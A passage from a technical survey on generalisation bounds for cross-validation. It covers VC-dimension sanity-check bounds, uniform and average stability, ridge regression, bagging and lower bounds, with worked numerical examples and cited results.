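These bounds depend on how rich the class of classifiers is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points 0 or 1, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Classifiers that predict 1 above some threshold on a single feature have d = 1, because they can give one point either label but can never label the lower of two points 1 and the higher 0. Straight lines in the plane, with either side labelled 1, have d = 3. A class that contains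 every lookup table over an infinite set of inputs has infinite VC dimension.

If d is finite, training error is close to risk for all classifiers in the class at once. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, quote Vapnik's result in the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier f in the class satisfies

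|training error − R(f)| < 2·√((d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(9/δ))/n).

At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.235 for d = 1, 0.52 for d = 10, and more than 1 for d ≥ 53.

Kearns and Ron wanted to rule out that leave-one-out could be much worse than this. They call such a result a sanity-check bound, since one usually expects cross-validation to do considerably better than training error and is only asking for assurance that it does not do considerably worse. For an ERM they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

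|leave-one-out estimate − R(A(S))| ≤ (8/δ)·√((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n).

Apart from constants and logarithms, this bound has the same √(d/n) term as Vapnik's, but the factor 1/δ makes it much larger when δ is small. In the running case with d = 1, the right-hand side is about 24, and it would take about 920,000 examples to bring it below 1.

The proof treats overestimates and underestimates separately. Underestimates are the easier case because, for an ERM, the cross-validation estimate is never below the training error, whatever the number of folds. Let f be the model trained on the full sample, and consider a fold model, trained on all but one fold. On the whole sample, f makes no more errors than the fold model, while on the fold model's training data, the fold model makes no more errors than f. The fold model must therefore make at least as many errors as f on the left-out fold, and summing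 over the folds gives the result. So any bound on how far the training error falls below the generalisation error also holds for the cross-validation estimate.

For an estimate that is too high, Kearns and Ron use its expectation, which is the algorithm risk at n − 1 examples. An ERM's risk is close to the lowest risk in the class at both n − 1 and n examples, so the estimate minus the risk of the full-sample model has expectation near zero. A bounded quantity with mean near zero that is rarely far below zero can't often be far above it. This is a Markov-type argument, hence 1/δ and not ln(1/δ). In general one can't replace it with a logarithm for leave-one-out, as the simple rule of predicting the majority label already shows. (Their separate claim that such stability of the risk is always necessary is wrong, according to Nachum and colleagues, but the upper bound does not use it.)

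The same proof shows why these results guarantee little more than training error does. In the running case with d = 1, the risk of an ERM is at most its training error plus 0.235. It is also at most the cross-validation estimate plus 0.235, but this bound is never tighter, because the cross-validation estimate is never below the training error. By this reasoning, the k extra training runs that cross-validation requires do not improve the upper bound on risk.

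Results for k folds have the same character. Anthony and Holden (1998), in *Cross-Validation for Binary Classification by Real-Valued Functions*, judge the k-fold estimate against the model trained on all the data, and Blum and colleagues note that their guarantees depend on the VC dimension and relate the estimate to the training error. For an ERM and losses between 0 and 1, Cornec proves

P(|k-fold estimate − R(A(S))| ≥ t) ≤ 5·(2n(1 − 1/k) + 1)^(4d/(1 − 1/k))·e^(−nt²/25) + e^(−2nt²/(25k)).

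The last term is the convexity bound with t/5 in place of t. The other term accounts for the difference in risk between the fold models and the full-sample model. For ten folds, n = 1,000 and d = 1, the smallest t for which the two terms sum to at most 0.05 is about 0.97. Cornec acknowledges that the bound is worse than the VC bound for training error.

These bounds are worst-case. Kearns and Ron mention cases where the leave-one-out estimate is off by order 1/√n, whatever the VC dimension d, while the training error is off by order √(d/n). But such cases can't be identified in advance from the VC dimension alone.

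### From the fold models to the full-sample model

The convexity bound holds for any learner, but no bound for the full-sample model can be equally general. For example, a learner could train well on up to 950 examples but return a useless model when given more. Ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples trains each model on 900, so it would estimate the risk of those models accurately but would not detect that the model trained on all 1,000 is useless.

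Cross-validation can also greatly overestimate the error of a quite reasonable learner. Nachum and colleagues analyse learners that recover a hidden linear rule. In a special case, each example has 950 random binary features, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the features in some hidden subset equal 1. The learner picks at random among the subsets that fit all its training data. Ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples trains each fold model on 900. At least 2⁵⁰ subsets fit those 900 examples, so a fold model almost certainly has the wrong one, and any wrong subset gives the wrong label half the time. The ten-fold estimate is therefore near 0.5, while the model trained on all 1,000 examples almost certainly finds the right subset and makes no mistakes. This learner is an ERM, but its class has VC dimension 950, which is far too high for the sanity-check bounds to help.

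One way to bound the full-sample classifier's error rate is to measure how often it disagrees with the fold models. Bax and Kooti point out that its error rate is at most that of a randomly chosen fold model plus the rate at which the two give different labels. Measuring this disagreement requires new inputs, but not their labels. *Some Theory For Practical Classifier Validation* (2015) warns against using the withheld examples, because the full-sample classifier has trained on them.

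Suppose we have 10,000 unlabelled inputs, and the full-sample model disagrees with the ten fold models on 3% of them on average. Splitting the failure probability equally between the two estimates gives a margin of 0.136 for the cross-validation estimate and 0.014 for the disagreement rate. With probability at least 95%, the risk of the full-sample model is then at most the ten-fold estimate plus 0.18. In the example with the hidden subset, the disagreement rate would be about 50% and the bound would be useless.

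Without extra inputs, one needs to know something about the learner. For nearest-neighbour rules, a new example affects predictions only in its own neighbourhood, and geometry limits the disagreement. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) takes a more general approach, adding a correction to the k-fold error for how unstable the learner is on the sample. The corrected bound approaches the k-fold error as n grows only if the measured instability and the allowance for its sampling error both vanish, which is again a condition on the learner.

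## Tail bounds for learners that no single example can change much

Uniform stability is a condition of this kind. It limits the effect of any single training example, whatever the other examples are. Train the learner on two data sets S and S′ of the same size that differ in only one example. The learner has uniform stability ε at that size if, for every such pair and every test point z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ ε.

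Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define stability by removing an example instead of replacing one. Let β be the constant for removal. Two data sets that differ in one example become identical once that example is removed from each, so ε, the constant for replacement, is at most 2β. A small ε does not imply a small β. Lei's function, which jumps between even and odd sample sizes, changes little when an example is replaced but a lot when one is removed.

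### The bound for leave-one-out

McDiarmid's inequality requires a bound on how much the estimate can change when one example is replaced. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and B, and replace the i-th example. The fold model that left this example out stays the same, but its test point is new, so its loss can change by up to B, which moves the average by at most B/n. Each of the other n − 1 fold models has one training example replaced, so its loss changes by at most ε. Together these changes move the average by at most ε, so the estimate changes by at most B/n + ε in total.

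The estimate has mean μ(n − 1), so McDiarmid's inequality gives the bound that Lei states:

P(|leave-one-out estimate − μ(n − 1)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2t²/(n(B/n + ε)²)).

Here ε is the stability at n − 1 examples. Solving for t gives

t = (B + nε)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With B = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.043, which is the Hoeffding half-width for 1,000 independent tests. Stability of ε = 1/n doubles it to 0.086. But with ε = 1/√n, or about 0.032, t is 1.40 and the bound is uninformative.

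t has one part of order 1/√n and another of order √n·ε. The second part vanishes as n grows only if ε shrinks faster than 1/√n, written ε = o(n^(−1/2)). The factor √n comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which allows each of the n examples to shift the estimate by ε independently of the others. At n = 1,000, ε must be below about 0.022 for t to be below 1, and below about 0.0013 for t to be below 0.1.

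### From the algorithm risk to the full-sample model

The risk of the full-sample model is also a function of the data, and one replacement changes it by at most ε. The difference between the leave-one-out estimate and this risk therefore changes by at most B/n + 2ε. Its mean is μ(n − 1) − μ(n), which is at most β in size because the two training sets differ by one removal. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to the difference itself gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

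|leave-one-out estimate − R(A(S))| ≤ β + (B + 2nε)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

This covers every gap in Lei's chain at once. The table assumes that β is no larger than ε and that ε is the same for 999 and 1,000 examples.

| Stability ε, n = 1,000 | t around the algorithm risk μ(999) | t around the risk of the full-sample model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 0.001 (1/n) | 0.086 | 0.130 |
| 0.005 | 0.258 | 0.477 |
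| 0.01 | 0.472 | 0.912 |
| 0.032 (1/√n) | 1.40 | 2.79 |

The same argument works for ten folds. If the stability is one divided by the size of the training set, the ten-fold estimate is within 0.086 of μ(900), while the bound for any learner gave 0.136 around the average risk of the fold models. Extending the bound to the full-sample model widens it more than for leave-one-out, because the full sample has 100 more examples than each fold model's training set. Adding them one at a time can change the expected risk by up to 0.105 in total, so t becomes 0.23, compared with 0.13 for leave-one-out. Cornec (2018), in *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimate for stable predictors*, also finds leave-one-out preferable for uniformly stable learners when n is large enough.

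### What leave-one-out gains over training error

Bousquet and Elisseeff prove two upper limits on the risk of the full-sample model, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(A(S)) ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + B)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

R(A(S)) ≤ leave-one-out estimate + β + (4nβ + B)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With β = 1/n in the running case, the margin is 0.196 for training error and 0.195 for leave-one-out. (Strictly, the second limit also needs the stability at n − 1 examples. The proof uses the value at n instead, which is slightly too small if stability improves with n, but at n = 1,000 the difference is negligible.)

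So leave-one-out takes 1,000 extra training runs to gain 0.001. The gain could hardly be larger, because removing an example changes the loss at that example by at most β, which keeps the training error and the leave-one-out estimate within β of each other on every sample. When β is small enough for the theorem to be useful, leave-one-out is not needed to correct the training error.

Leave-one-out is more useful for learners that fit their training data perfectly, such as the memorising classifier from the coin-flip example. This classifier has the worst possible uniform stability, because removing an example can change the loss at that example from 0 to 1. But it predicts 0 at any x outside its table, and replacing a training example changes that prediction only if the new example has exactly that x, which has probability zero when x varies continuously. The derivation above uses each fold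 model's loss only on its held-out example, so it applies with ε = 0, and the leave-one-out estimate is within 0.043 of the risk.

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, suggest using leave-one-out with a definition of stability that considers only test points outside the training set. They add that proving such stability for realistic learners that fit their data perfectly would take more work.

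### The stability of ridge regression

Proofs of uniform stability usually rely on a penalty that stops the model from following any one example too closely. Ridge regression, for instance, chooses the weights w that minimise

J(w) = (1/n)·Σ(yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + λ‖w‖².

Suppose that the feature vectors have length at most 1, the labels lie between −½ and ½, and λ is at least 1. Since the minimum of J is at most J(0), which is at most ¼, the fitted weight vector has length at most ½. Predictions then also lie between −½ and ½, and the squared loss lies between 0 and 1. If a prediction moves by a, its loss changes by at most 2|a|.

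The stability constant follows in three steps:

1. Let w and w′ be the weights for two training sets that differ in one example, and let d be the length of w − w′. Because of the penalty, the first objective is at least λd² higher at w′ than at its minimum w, and the second is at least λd² higher at w than at w′.
2. Add the two inequalities. The penalties and the losses on shared examples cancel, which leaves only the losses on the old and new examples, divided by n. Each loss differs by at most 2d between the two models, so 2λd² ≤ 4d/n, and d ≤ 2/(λn).
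3. At any test point the predictions differ by at most d and the losses by at most 2d, so ε ≤ 4/(λn).

The same argument works for any convex loss, not just squared loss, that changes by at most σ per unit change in the prediction. For feature vectors of length at most κ, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn). Their result also covers kernel methods, which are linear in a much larger set of features. For ridge regression, they set σ to twice the range of the labels, which is valid only if no prediction differs from its label by more than that range. Cornec explicitly assumes a limit on these differences.

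With λ = 1, ε is 0.004, and t is 0.21 around the algorithm risk and 0.39 around the risk of the full-sample model. With λ = 10, the two values of t fall to 0.060 and 0.078, but the penalty then forces every prediction to within 0.05 of zero. With λ = 0.1, t around the algorithm risk is 1.76, even if the loss still stays below 1. The bound is therefore informative only for penalties that restrict the model severely.

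### When the penalty shrinks with the sample

In practice, a penalty this heavy would often reduce accuracy too much. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) note in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* that for general convex problems the best expected loss requires λ of about 1/√n, which gives ε of the same order. Gradient descent has a similar trade-off on smooth convex losses, where limiting the sum of its step sizes makes it more stable but leaves a higher training error.

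At ε ≈ 1/√n McDiarmid's inequality gives no useful bound, but this is partly a weakness of the method. For each example, Bousquet and colleagues consider the difference between a model's risk and its loss at that example, averaged over models trained with a random replacement for that example. The average of these n differences is within 2ε of the gap between risk and training error. Each difference has mean zero given the other examples, and replacing one of those examples changes it by at most 2ε, so any two differences have covariance at most 4ε². McDiarmid's inequality doesn't use this fact and would give the same bound even if all the differences fluctuated together.

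For losses between 0 and 1, the average of the differences has variance at most 4ε² + 1/n. With ε = 1/√n and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.005, and Chebyshev's inequality puts the training error within 0.38 of the risk at δ = 0.05. This margin is still wide, but McDiarmid's inequality gave no guarantee here.

Getting an exponential bound from the weak correlation is harder. Feldman and Vondrák made a first improvement in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) and a larger one a year later. Bousquet and colleagues then shortened the proof and removed a logarithmic factor. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) shows that any further improvement can be at most logarithmic. The table gives the order of each bound for a fixed δ.

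| Result | Gap between risk and training error | At ε = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | √n·ε + 1/√n | does not shrink |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √ε + 1/√n | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε·(log n)² + 1/√n | (log n)²/√n |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | ε·log n + 1/√n | (log n)/√n |
| Lower bound, 2020 | ε + 1/√n | 1/√n |

The three sharper upper bounds are for training error only. Loosening each by β makes it hold for leave-one-out too, because the two estimates differ by at most β.

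The constants in these newer bounds make them useless at moderate sample sizes. With those from Bousquet and colleagues' proof, the limit at ε = 1/√n is about 88 for n = 1,000 and falls below 1 only at about 50 million examples. Even at ε = 1/n, the limit for n = 1,000 is 3.4, so the older method gives the better exponential bound in the running example.

### Learners that are not uniformly stable

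Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that uniform stability under the 0–1 loss can only be 0 or 1. If replacing one example can flip a single predicted label, even on one unlikely data set, the loss there changes by 1, so the uniform stability is 1. This is true of every classifier that learns anything from its data, including the rule that always predicts the majority label, since one example can change the majority when the classes are nearly tied.

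Some classifiers predict a label of −1 or 1 from the sign of a real-valued output f(x). For these, a loss that changes gradually with the output can replace the 0–1 loss. It is 1 when the sign is wrong, falls linearly as the output moves from zero towards the correct side, and reaches 0 at a distance γ. If removing a training example changes the output by at most β, it changes this loss by at most β/γ. The new loss is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on its risk is also an upper bound on the error rate.

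The remedy does not help much in the running case. For a support vector machine, a classifier that penalises outputs on the wrong side of a margin, removing an example changes the output by at most κ²/(2λn), but the size of the output is also below κ²/(2λ). If γ is larger than κ²/(2λ), the new loss is positive everywhere, and if γ is smaller, β/γ exceeds 1/n. The resulting upper limit on the error rate is at least 0.19 for every λ and γ, whereas a hold-out test on 200 examples can give a limit of 0.015.

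The leave-one-out bound can also be uninformative for learners with real-valued predictions. For example, the share of positive labels among the k nearest neighbours can change by 1/k when one neighbour changes, however large n is. At n = 1,000, k must be at least 45 for the bound to fall below 1.

The Lasso replaces ridge regression's penalty with λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which sets many weights to exactly zero. When two features are nearly interchangeable, a single example can determine which one the Lasso keeps. Suppose that λ = 0.2 and that all 1,000 examples have y = 1, with x = (1, 1) for the first 999 and x = (1, 0) for the last. The weights are then (0.9, 0). If the last example has x = (0, 1) instead, the weights are (0, 0.9). At the test point x = (1, 0), y = 1, the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0 and the squared loss rises from 0.01 to 1. With a million examples, one replacement would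 have the same effect.

Such data sets may be very rare, but uniform stability must hold on them too. Bartel and Hielscher (2021), in *Concentration Inequalities for Cross-validation in Scattered Data Approximation*, use a version of McDiarmid's inequality that allows for rare exceptions. They study leave-one-out cross-validation with squared error and noiseless responses, and set aside the samples on which the fitted function behaves badly. If these samples have probability 0.01 and ε = 1/n on all the others, t rises only from 0.086 to 0.112, with t now measured from the estimate's mean over those other samples.

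### Stability through bagging

Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, trains a learner on many random resamples of the data and averages the predictions. Suppose that each resample consists of b of the n examples without repeats, that the average runs over all possible resamples, and that predictions lie between 0 and 1. Each example appears in a fraction b/n of the resamples, and replacing it can change only the models trained on those. The averaged prediction therefore changes by at most b/n, which is a uniform stability bound that holds for any learner.

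For a loss that changes no faster than the prediction, such as absolute error, this means ε ≤ b/n. In the running case, the leave-one-out bound then falls below 1 only if each model trains on 22 examples or fewer. With ordinary bootstrap samples, the upper limit on ε is about 0.632, so uniform stability does not give a useful bound.

Soloff, Barber and Willett, in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2024), prove a different kind of stability that holds for much larger resamples. For any base learner with predictions between 0 and 1, any data set and any test input, the share of examples whose removal changes the averaged prediction by more than a is at most

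b/(4(n − 1)(n − b)a²).

With b = 500 and n = 1,000, at most about 10% of the examples can change a prediction by more than 0.05. This is because the separate models' predictions have variance at most ¼, and whether one example is in a resample is almost uncorrelated with whether another is, so only a few examples can each account for a large part of that variance.

This guarantee holds for every data set and test input, but it limits the change in the prediction only on average over the example removed. A single example can still change the prediction by 0.5 if the base learner predicts 1 when that example is present and 0 when it is absent. McDiarmid's inequality needs a limit for every example, so this guarantee is not enough to apply it. But if the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the learner ignores their order, the guarantee also limits the expected change from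 removing any particular example. Bagging therefore makes the averaged prediction stable on average, though a label obtained by thresholding that prediction can still flip.

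## Tail bounds when the learner is stable only on average

For many learners, removing a training example has a small effect on average but can have a large effect in the worst case. Under the single-nearest-neighbour rule, removing an example can change the prediction at a fresh point only if that example was the point's nearest neighbour. If the features vary continuously, each of the n examples has probability 1/n of being the nearest. The 0–1 loss therefore changes by at most 1/n on average, although the rule's uniform stability is 1.

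### Ways of averaging the change

Let Δ be the change in the loss at a fresh test point when one example leaves the training set:

Δ = ℓ(A(S), Z) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), Z),

where S⁻ⁱ is the sample without its i-th example. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for L_q Stable Learning Rules*, compare most of the definitions below. The averages run over both the sample and the test point.

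| Notion | What must be small | Other notions it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | the largest possible size of Δ | all of the others |
| L_q stability, q ≥ 2 | β_q, the q-th root of the average of the size of Δ to the power q | mean-square, hypothesis, loss, error |
| Mean-square stability | the average of Δ², which is β₂² | hypothesis, loss, error |
| Hypothesis stability | β₁, the average size of Δ | error |
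| Loss stability | the average square of Δ minus the change in risk | none |
| Error stability | the average change in risk | none |

The names vary between papers. Nachum and colleagues use "loss stability" for what the table calls error stability. Kumar, Lokshtanov and colleagues (2013) define the table's loss stability in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Cross-Validation via Loss Stability* by replacing an example instead of removing it.

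For losses between 0 and 1, the change in loss Δ satisfies Δ² ≤ |Δ|, so hypothesis stability also implies mean-square stability, but possibly with a poor constant. Two learners can both have hypothesis stability 1/n and differ in mean-square stability. If the loss always changes by 1/n, the average of Δ² is 1/n². If it changes by 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise stays the same, the average of Δ² is 1/n.

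### A small mean squared error

For losses between 0 and B and a learner that ignores the order of its examples, Lei proves that hypothesis stability ε gives

E[(leave-one-out estimate − R(A(S)))²] ≤ B²/n + 6Bε.

The proof is short:

1. Expand the square into E[R²] − 2·E[R·CV] + E[CV²], where R is the risk of the full-sample model and CV is the leave-one-out estimate.
2. Write each term as an expected product of two losses. For R², these are the losses of the full-sample model at two fresh points, Z and Z′. For R·CV, they are its loss at Z and the loss at Z₁ of the model that left out Z₁. For CV², they are the losses at Z₁ and Z₂ of the models that left those examples out, plus squared terms that add at most B²/n.
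3. Compare the products for R² and R·CV by swapping labels. All the examples come from the same distribution, so renaming them does not change an expectation. In the product for R², put a new example Z₁′ in the training set in place of Z₁, and use Z₁ as the test point in place of Z′.
4. Both products now contain a loss at Z and a loss at Z₁. At Z, the two models differ by one replacement, so their losses differ by at most 2ε on average. At Z₁, they differ by one removal, so their losses differ by at most ε. The factor that multiplies each difference is at most B, so the two expected products differ by at most 3Bε.
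5. A similar swap shows that the products for CV² and R·CV also differ by at most 3Bε.

Chebyshev's inequality then gives t = √((B²/n + 6Bε)/δ). With ε = 1/n in the running case, the mean squared error is at most 0.007 and t is 0.37. This value of t applies to the single-nearest-neighbour rule under any distribution with continuous features, and it is close to the 0.35 from Rogers and Wagner's bound for that rule.

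Uniform stability of 1/n gave a bound of 0.086 on the deviation from the algorithm risk. For deviation from the risk of the full-sample model, with stability defined by removal as it is here, the bound is 0.22. The gap between this bound and the one from Chebyshev's inequality widens quickly as δ shrinks. At δ = 0.001, uniform stability gives 0.31, while Chebyshev's inequality gives 2.6, which guarantees nothing.

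Lei's bound tends to zero whenever ε does, however slowly, whereas the bound from McDiarmid's inequality does so only if ε shrinks faster than 1/√n. With a million examples and ε = 1/√n, Lei's bound gives t = 0.35 at δ = 0.05.

### Why the tail falls slowly

Hypothesis stability alone cannot give an exponential bound, even with a sharper proof than the one from Chebyshev's inequality. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, and a learner predicts 0 everywhere unless its training set contains at least 547 positive labels. With 547 or more, it becomes the counting classifier, which predicts according to whether the number of positive labels in the training set is even or odd.

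A sample of 1,000 contains 548 or more positive labels with probability about 0.0013. On every such sample, all the fold models are counting classifiers, so the leave-one-out estimate differs from the risk by 0.5. Removing an example changes the model only if the sample has at least 548 positives and the example is positive, so the hypothesis stability is about 0.0007, which is below 1/n. Any bound that assumes only hypothesis stability of 1/n must therefore have t of at least 0.5 at δ = 0.001.

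The mean squared error is small here because bad samples are rare. Stability on average over samples limits how often many losses can change together, but not how large the error is when they do.

### Controlling every moment

A tail bound can improve on Chebyshev's inequality by using higher moments. Write ‖X‖_q for the q-th root of E[|X|^q]. Markov's inequality, applied to the q-th power of |X|, gives

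P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ (‖X‖_q/t)^q.

Markov's inequality gives P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ (‖X‖_q/t)^q, and Chebyshev's inequality is the case q = 2. If ‖X‖_q is at most κ√q for every q, choosing q = t²/(eκ²) gives the bound exp(−t²/(2eκ²)), provided this q is at least 1. Celisse and Guedj introduced the coefficients β_q in 2016 to derive tail bounds from moments in this way. According to Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári, Celisse and Guedj used these coefficients to bound the moments of the leave-one-out error, and derived exponential tail bounds for ridge regression.

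Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári instead use an exponential form of the Efron–Stein inequality, which Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart had proved for replacing an example. Let g be the estimate, let g₋ᵢ be any function of the data without the i-th example, and let V = Σ(g − g₋ᵢ)². The ordinary inequality states that Var(g) ≤ E[V]. If no difference g − g₋ᵢ exceeds 1 in size, the exponential version for removal is

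ln E[e^(λ(g − E[g]))] ≤ (λθ/(1 − λθ))·ln E[e^(λV/θ)]

for 0 < λ ≤ 1 and any θ > 0 with λθ < 1. Chernoff's method turns this into a tail bound for g, so what remains is to show that V is rarely large. For that, the authors require 2nβ²_(4q) plus a term for the size of the losses to grow no faster than linearly in q. For losses between 0 and 1, they conclude that with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|leave-one-out estimate − R(A(S))| ≤ β₁ + 4√((nβ₂² + C₁)·ln(2/δ)) + C₂·ln(2/δ),

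where C₁ and C₂ depend on the growth of the moments and on a parameter that one can optimise.

In the running case, this bound gives 1.14 even if every β_q is 1/n, so it guarantees nothing. The table shows the half-widths for a million examples, again with every stability coefficient equal to 1/n.

| Failure probability, n = 1,000,000 | Lei's bound with Chebyshev | Exponential Efron–Stein | Uniform stability with McDiarmid |
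|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 0.084 | 0.057 | 0.010 |
| 0.000001 | none | 0.089 | 0.013 |

The exponential bound is better than Chebyshev's only for failure probabilities below about 0.0025. (If every β_q is 1/n, the loss practically never changes by more than that, so uniform stability would serve as well. The exponential Efron–Stein bound matters when β_q increases with q.)

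The bound is also of little use for classification, although Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári give the 0–1 loss as a reason to look beyond uniform stability. Under this loss Δ is −1, 0 or 1, so β₂² equals β₁. If removing an example changes the loss with probability 1/n, then nβ₂² is 1 at every sample size, and the square-root term alone exceeds 1.

*An a Priori Exponential Tail Bound for k-Folds Cross-Validation* (Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári, 2017) gives a similar theorem for k folds, but it is false as stated. The proof bounds the difference between two models' losses on different folds by a stability coefficient, which measures only how their losses differ on the same examples. A learner that always returns the same classifier has stability coefficients of zero, so the theorem implies that its k-fold estimate equals its risk. However, with 1,000 examples and a risk of 0.5, the estimate has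 a standard deviation of 0.016. The 2019 theorem includes a term for this noise but covers only leave-one-out.

### Unbounded losses and ridge regression

Squared error has no upper limit when the responses are unbounded, as they are under Gaussian noise. Uniform stability then fails even for ridge regression, because a single extreme enough response can change the weights by any amount.

The moments can still be small. For a fixed penalty and bounded features, Celisse and Guedj's result, as Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári report it, is

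β_q ≤ C·‖Y‖²_(2q)/n,

where Y is the response and C depends on the penalty and the features. For Gaussian responses ‖Y‖²_(2q) grows in proportion to q, so this limit on β_q is of order q/n. That is finite for every q but increases too fast for the exponential Efron–Stein bound, because β²_(4q) may then grow like q² and the condition allows only linear growth. The 2017 paper suggests that responses with roughly exponential tails would satisfy the condition, but this does not follow from the ridge result. Through that result, the condition holds only for responses with lighter tails than the Gaussian.

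Lei covers the Gaussian case with sub-Weibull variables, a family that allows heavier tails. A variable X is sub-Weibull with scale κ and exponent α if

P(|X| ≥ κt) ≤ 2·exp(−t^(1/α)) for every t > 0.

Gaussian variables have α = ½, and their squares have α = 1. Larger values of α allow heavier tails.

Suppose that the losses have scale B and that replacing a training example changes them by an amount with scale ε, both with exponent α. Lei proves that the leave-one-out estimate minus μ(n − 1) is then sub-Weibull with exponent α + ½ and scale

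2^(α+½)·(2B/√n + √n·ε),

up to a constant that depends on α. The proof reveals the examples one at a time, as in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality. Instead of Hoeffding's lemma, which needs bounded terms, it uses an inequality of Rio's for martingales, which bounds the q-th moment of a sum by those of its terms.

For squared error with Gaussian noise, α is 1 and the exponent of the estimate is 3/2. The tail falls like exp(−t^(2/3)) in units of the scale, more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power of t. The term √n·ε remains, so ε must shrink faster than 1/√n. If the squared errors average 1 and ε = 1/n, Lei's constants give t of about 3.4 at n = 1,000 and 0.11 at n = 1,000,000. The result matters mainly because it shows that exponential-type tails do not require bounded losses. Lei notes that the result extends to k folds.

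### How much averaging over folds helps

Blum and colleagues left open how much more accurate k-fold cross-validation is than a hold-out test on one fold. The answer depends on the covariance between folds. Kumar and colleagues bound that covariance by the loss stability γ:

Var(D̄) ≤ Var(D₁)/k + (1 − 1/k)·γ.

As before, D₁ is the error of a single fold's estimate and D̄ is the average error over the k folds.

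Loss stability, which central limit theorems for cross-validation also use, is unaffected by any change that raises the loss equally at every test point. Such a change raises the model's risk and its test loss by the same amount, so it does not affect D̄.

To prove the bound, Kumar and colleagues take two examples, Z₁ and Z₂, from different folds. The model tested on Z₁ has trained on Z₂, and the model tested on Z₂ has trained on Z₁. The covariance is the expected product of the two losses, each minus its model's risk. This expectation would be zero if either model had trained on a fresh example instead of the other model's test example. One can therefore replace each factor with the amount it changes under this substitution, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the expected product of these changes by γ.

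In the running case with ten folds, Var(D₁)/k is at most 0.00025. If replacing an example never changes the loss by more than 1/n, γ is at most 0.000001 and Chebyshev's inequality gives t = 0.071, about half the 0.136 that holds for any learner. If replacing an example instead changes the 0–1 loss with probability 1/n, γ can be as large as 0.001. Then t is 0.15, so the bound that holds for any learner is tighter.

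The theorem is nearly optimal in the sense that the covariance is at least γ/2 for a learner that predicts the sample mean under squared error. But Nachum and colleagues show that it can be very loose for other learners, including the majority rule.

Error stability cannot replace loss stability here. The counting classifier always has risk 0.5 on coin-flip labels, so its error stability is zero, but its leave-one-out losses are all equal, so averaging them does not reduce the variance. Kumar and colleagues construct similar learners for k folds, using a class of VC dimension 2. For these learners, the variance falls only by a constant factor, however many folds there are.

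Kale, Kumar and Vassilvitskii published the first bound of this type in 2011, using mean-square stability. As Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári quote it, the second term is (1 − 1/k)·β·√(V/2), where V is the variance for one fold and β is the root-mean-square change in the loss. In 2026, Nachum and colleagues reported that the proof wrongly equates two conditional expectations. One involves the loss on a fixed test fold and the other averages the loss over an independent test point, so they differ in general. The proof therefore does not establish the 2011 bound, but the argument that bounds the covariance by γ does not use this step.

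Both theorems concern Blum and colleagues' k-fold hypothesis, which picks a fold model at random. A guarantee for the model trained on the full sample therefore also requires a bound on how much its risk differs from the fold models' average risk.

Bagging provides such a limit when each model trains on b of the n examples and its predictions lie between 0 and 1. The argument behind Soloff, Barber and Willett's guarantee shows that, for every data set and test input, the mean squared change in the averaged prediction is at most

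b/(4(n − 1)(n − b))

when the mean is over the example removed. With b = 500 and n = 1,000, this is 0.00025.

For responses between 0 and 1 and absolute loss, the loss changes by no more than the prediction does. When one training example is replaced, the predictions before and after are independent draws from the same distribution, given the other examples. Their mean squared difference is therefore at most twice the limit for removing an example, so γ is at most about 0.0005. Kumar and colleagues' theorem with k = n then bounds the variance by 0.00075, and by Chebyshev's inequality the leave-one-out estimate is within 0.123 of the average risk of the fold models.

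The risk of the full-sample model differs from that average by at most √0.00025, or 0.016, on every sample. So for any base learner and distribution, the leave-one-out estimate has at least a 95% probability of being within 0.14 of the risk of the bagged model trained on all 1,000 examples. Neither uniform stability nor hypothesis stability, through Lei's bound, gives a t below 1 for this learner.

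## Lower bounds: what cross-validation cannot achieve

A bound may be wide because the proof is weak or because the estimate itself is poor. Lower bounds distinguish these cases by giving learners and distributions for which the estimate is provably poor. The counting classifier is one such learner, but nobody would use it in practice. The majority classifier, a common baseline, is a more natural example. It ignores the features and predicts the more common label in its training data, or 0 if the labels tie. It is an ERM over the two constant classifiers, a class of VC dimension 1.

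### The majority classifier on coin-flip labels

Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so that the risk is 0.5 whichever label the classifier predicts, and suppose n is even.

If exactly half the labels are positive, leaving out any example puts the opposite label ahead by one, so the fold model predicts that label and is wrong on the held-out example. The leave-one-out estimate is therefore 1, although the risk is 0.5.

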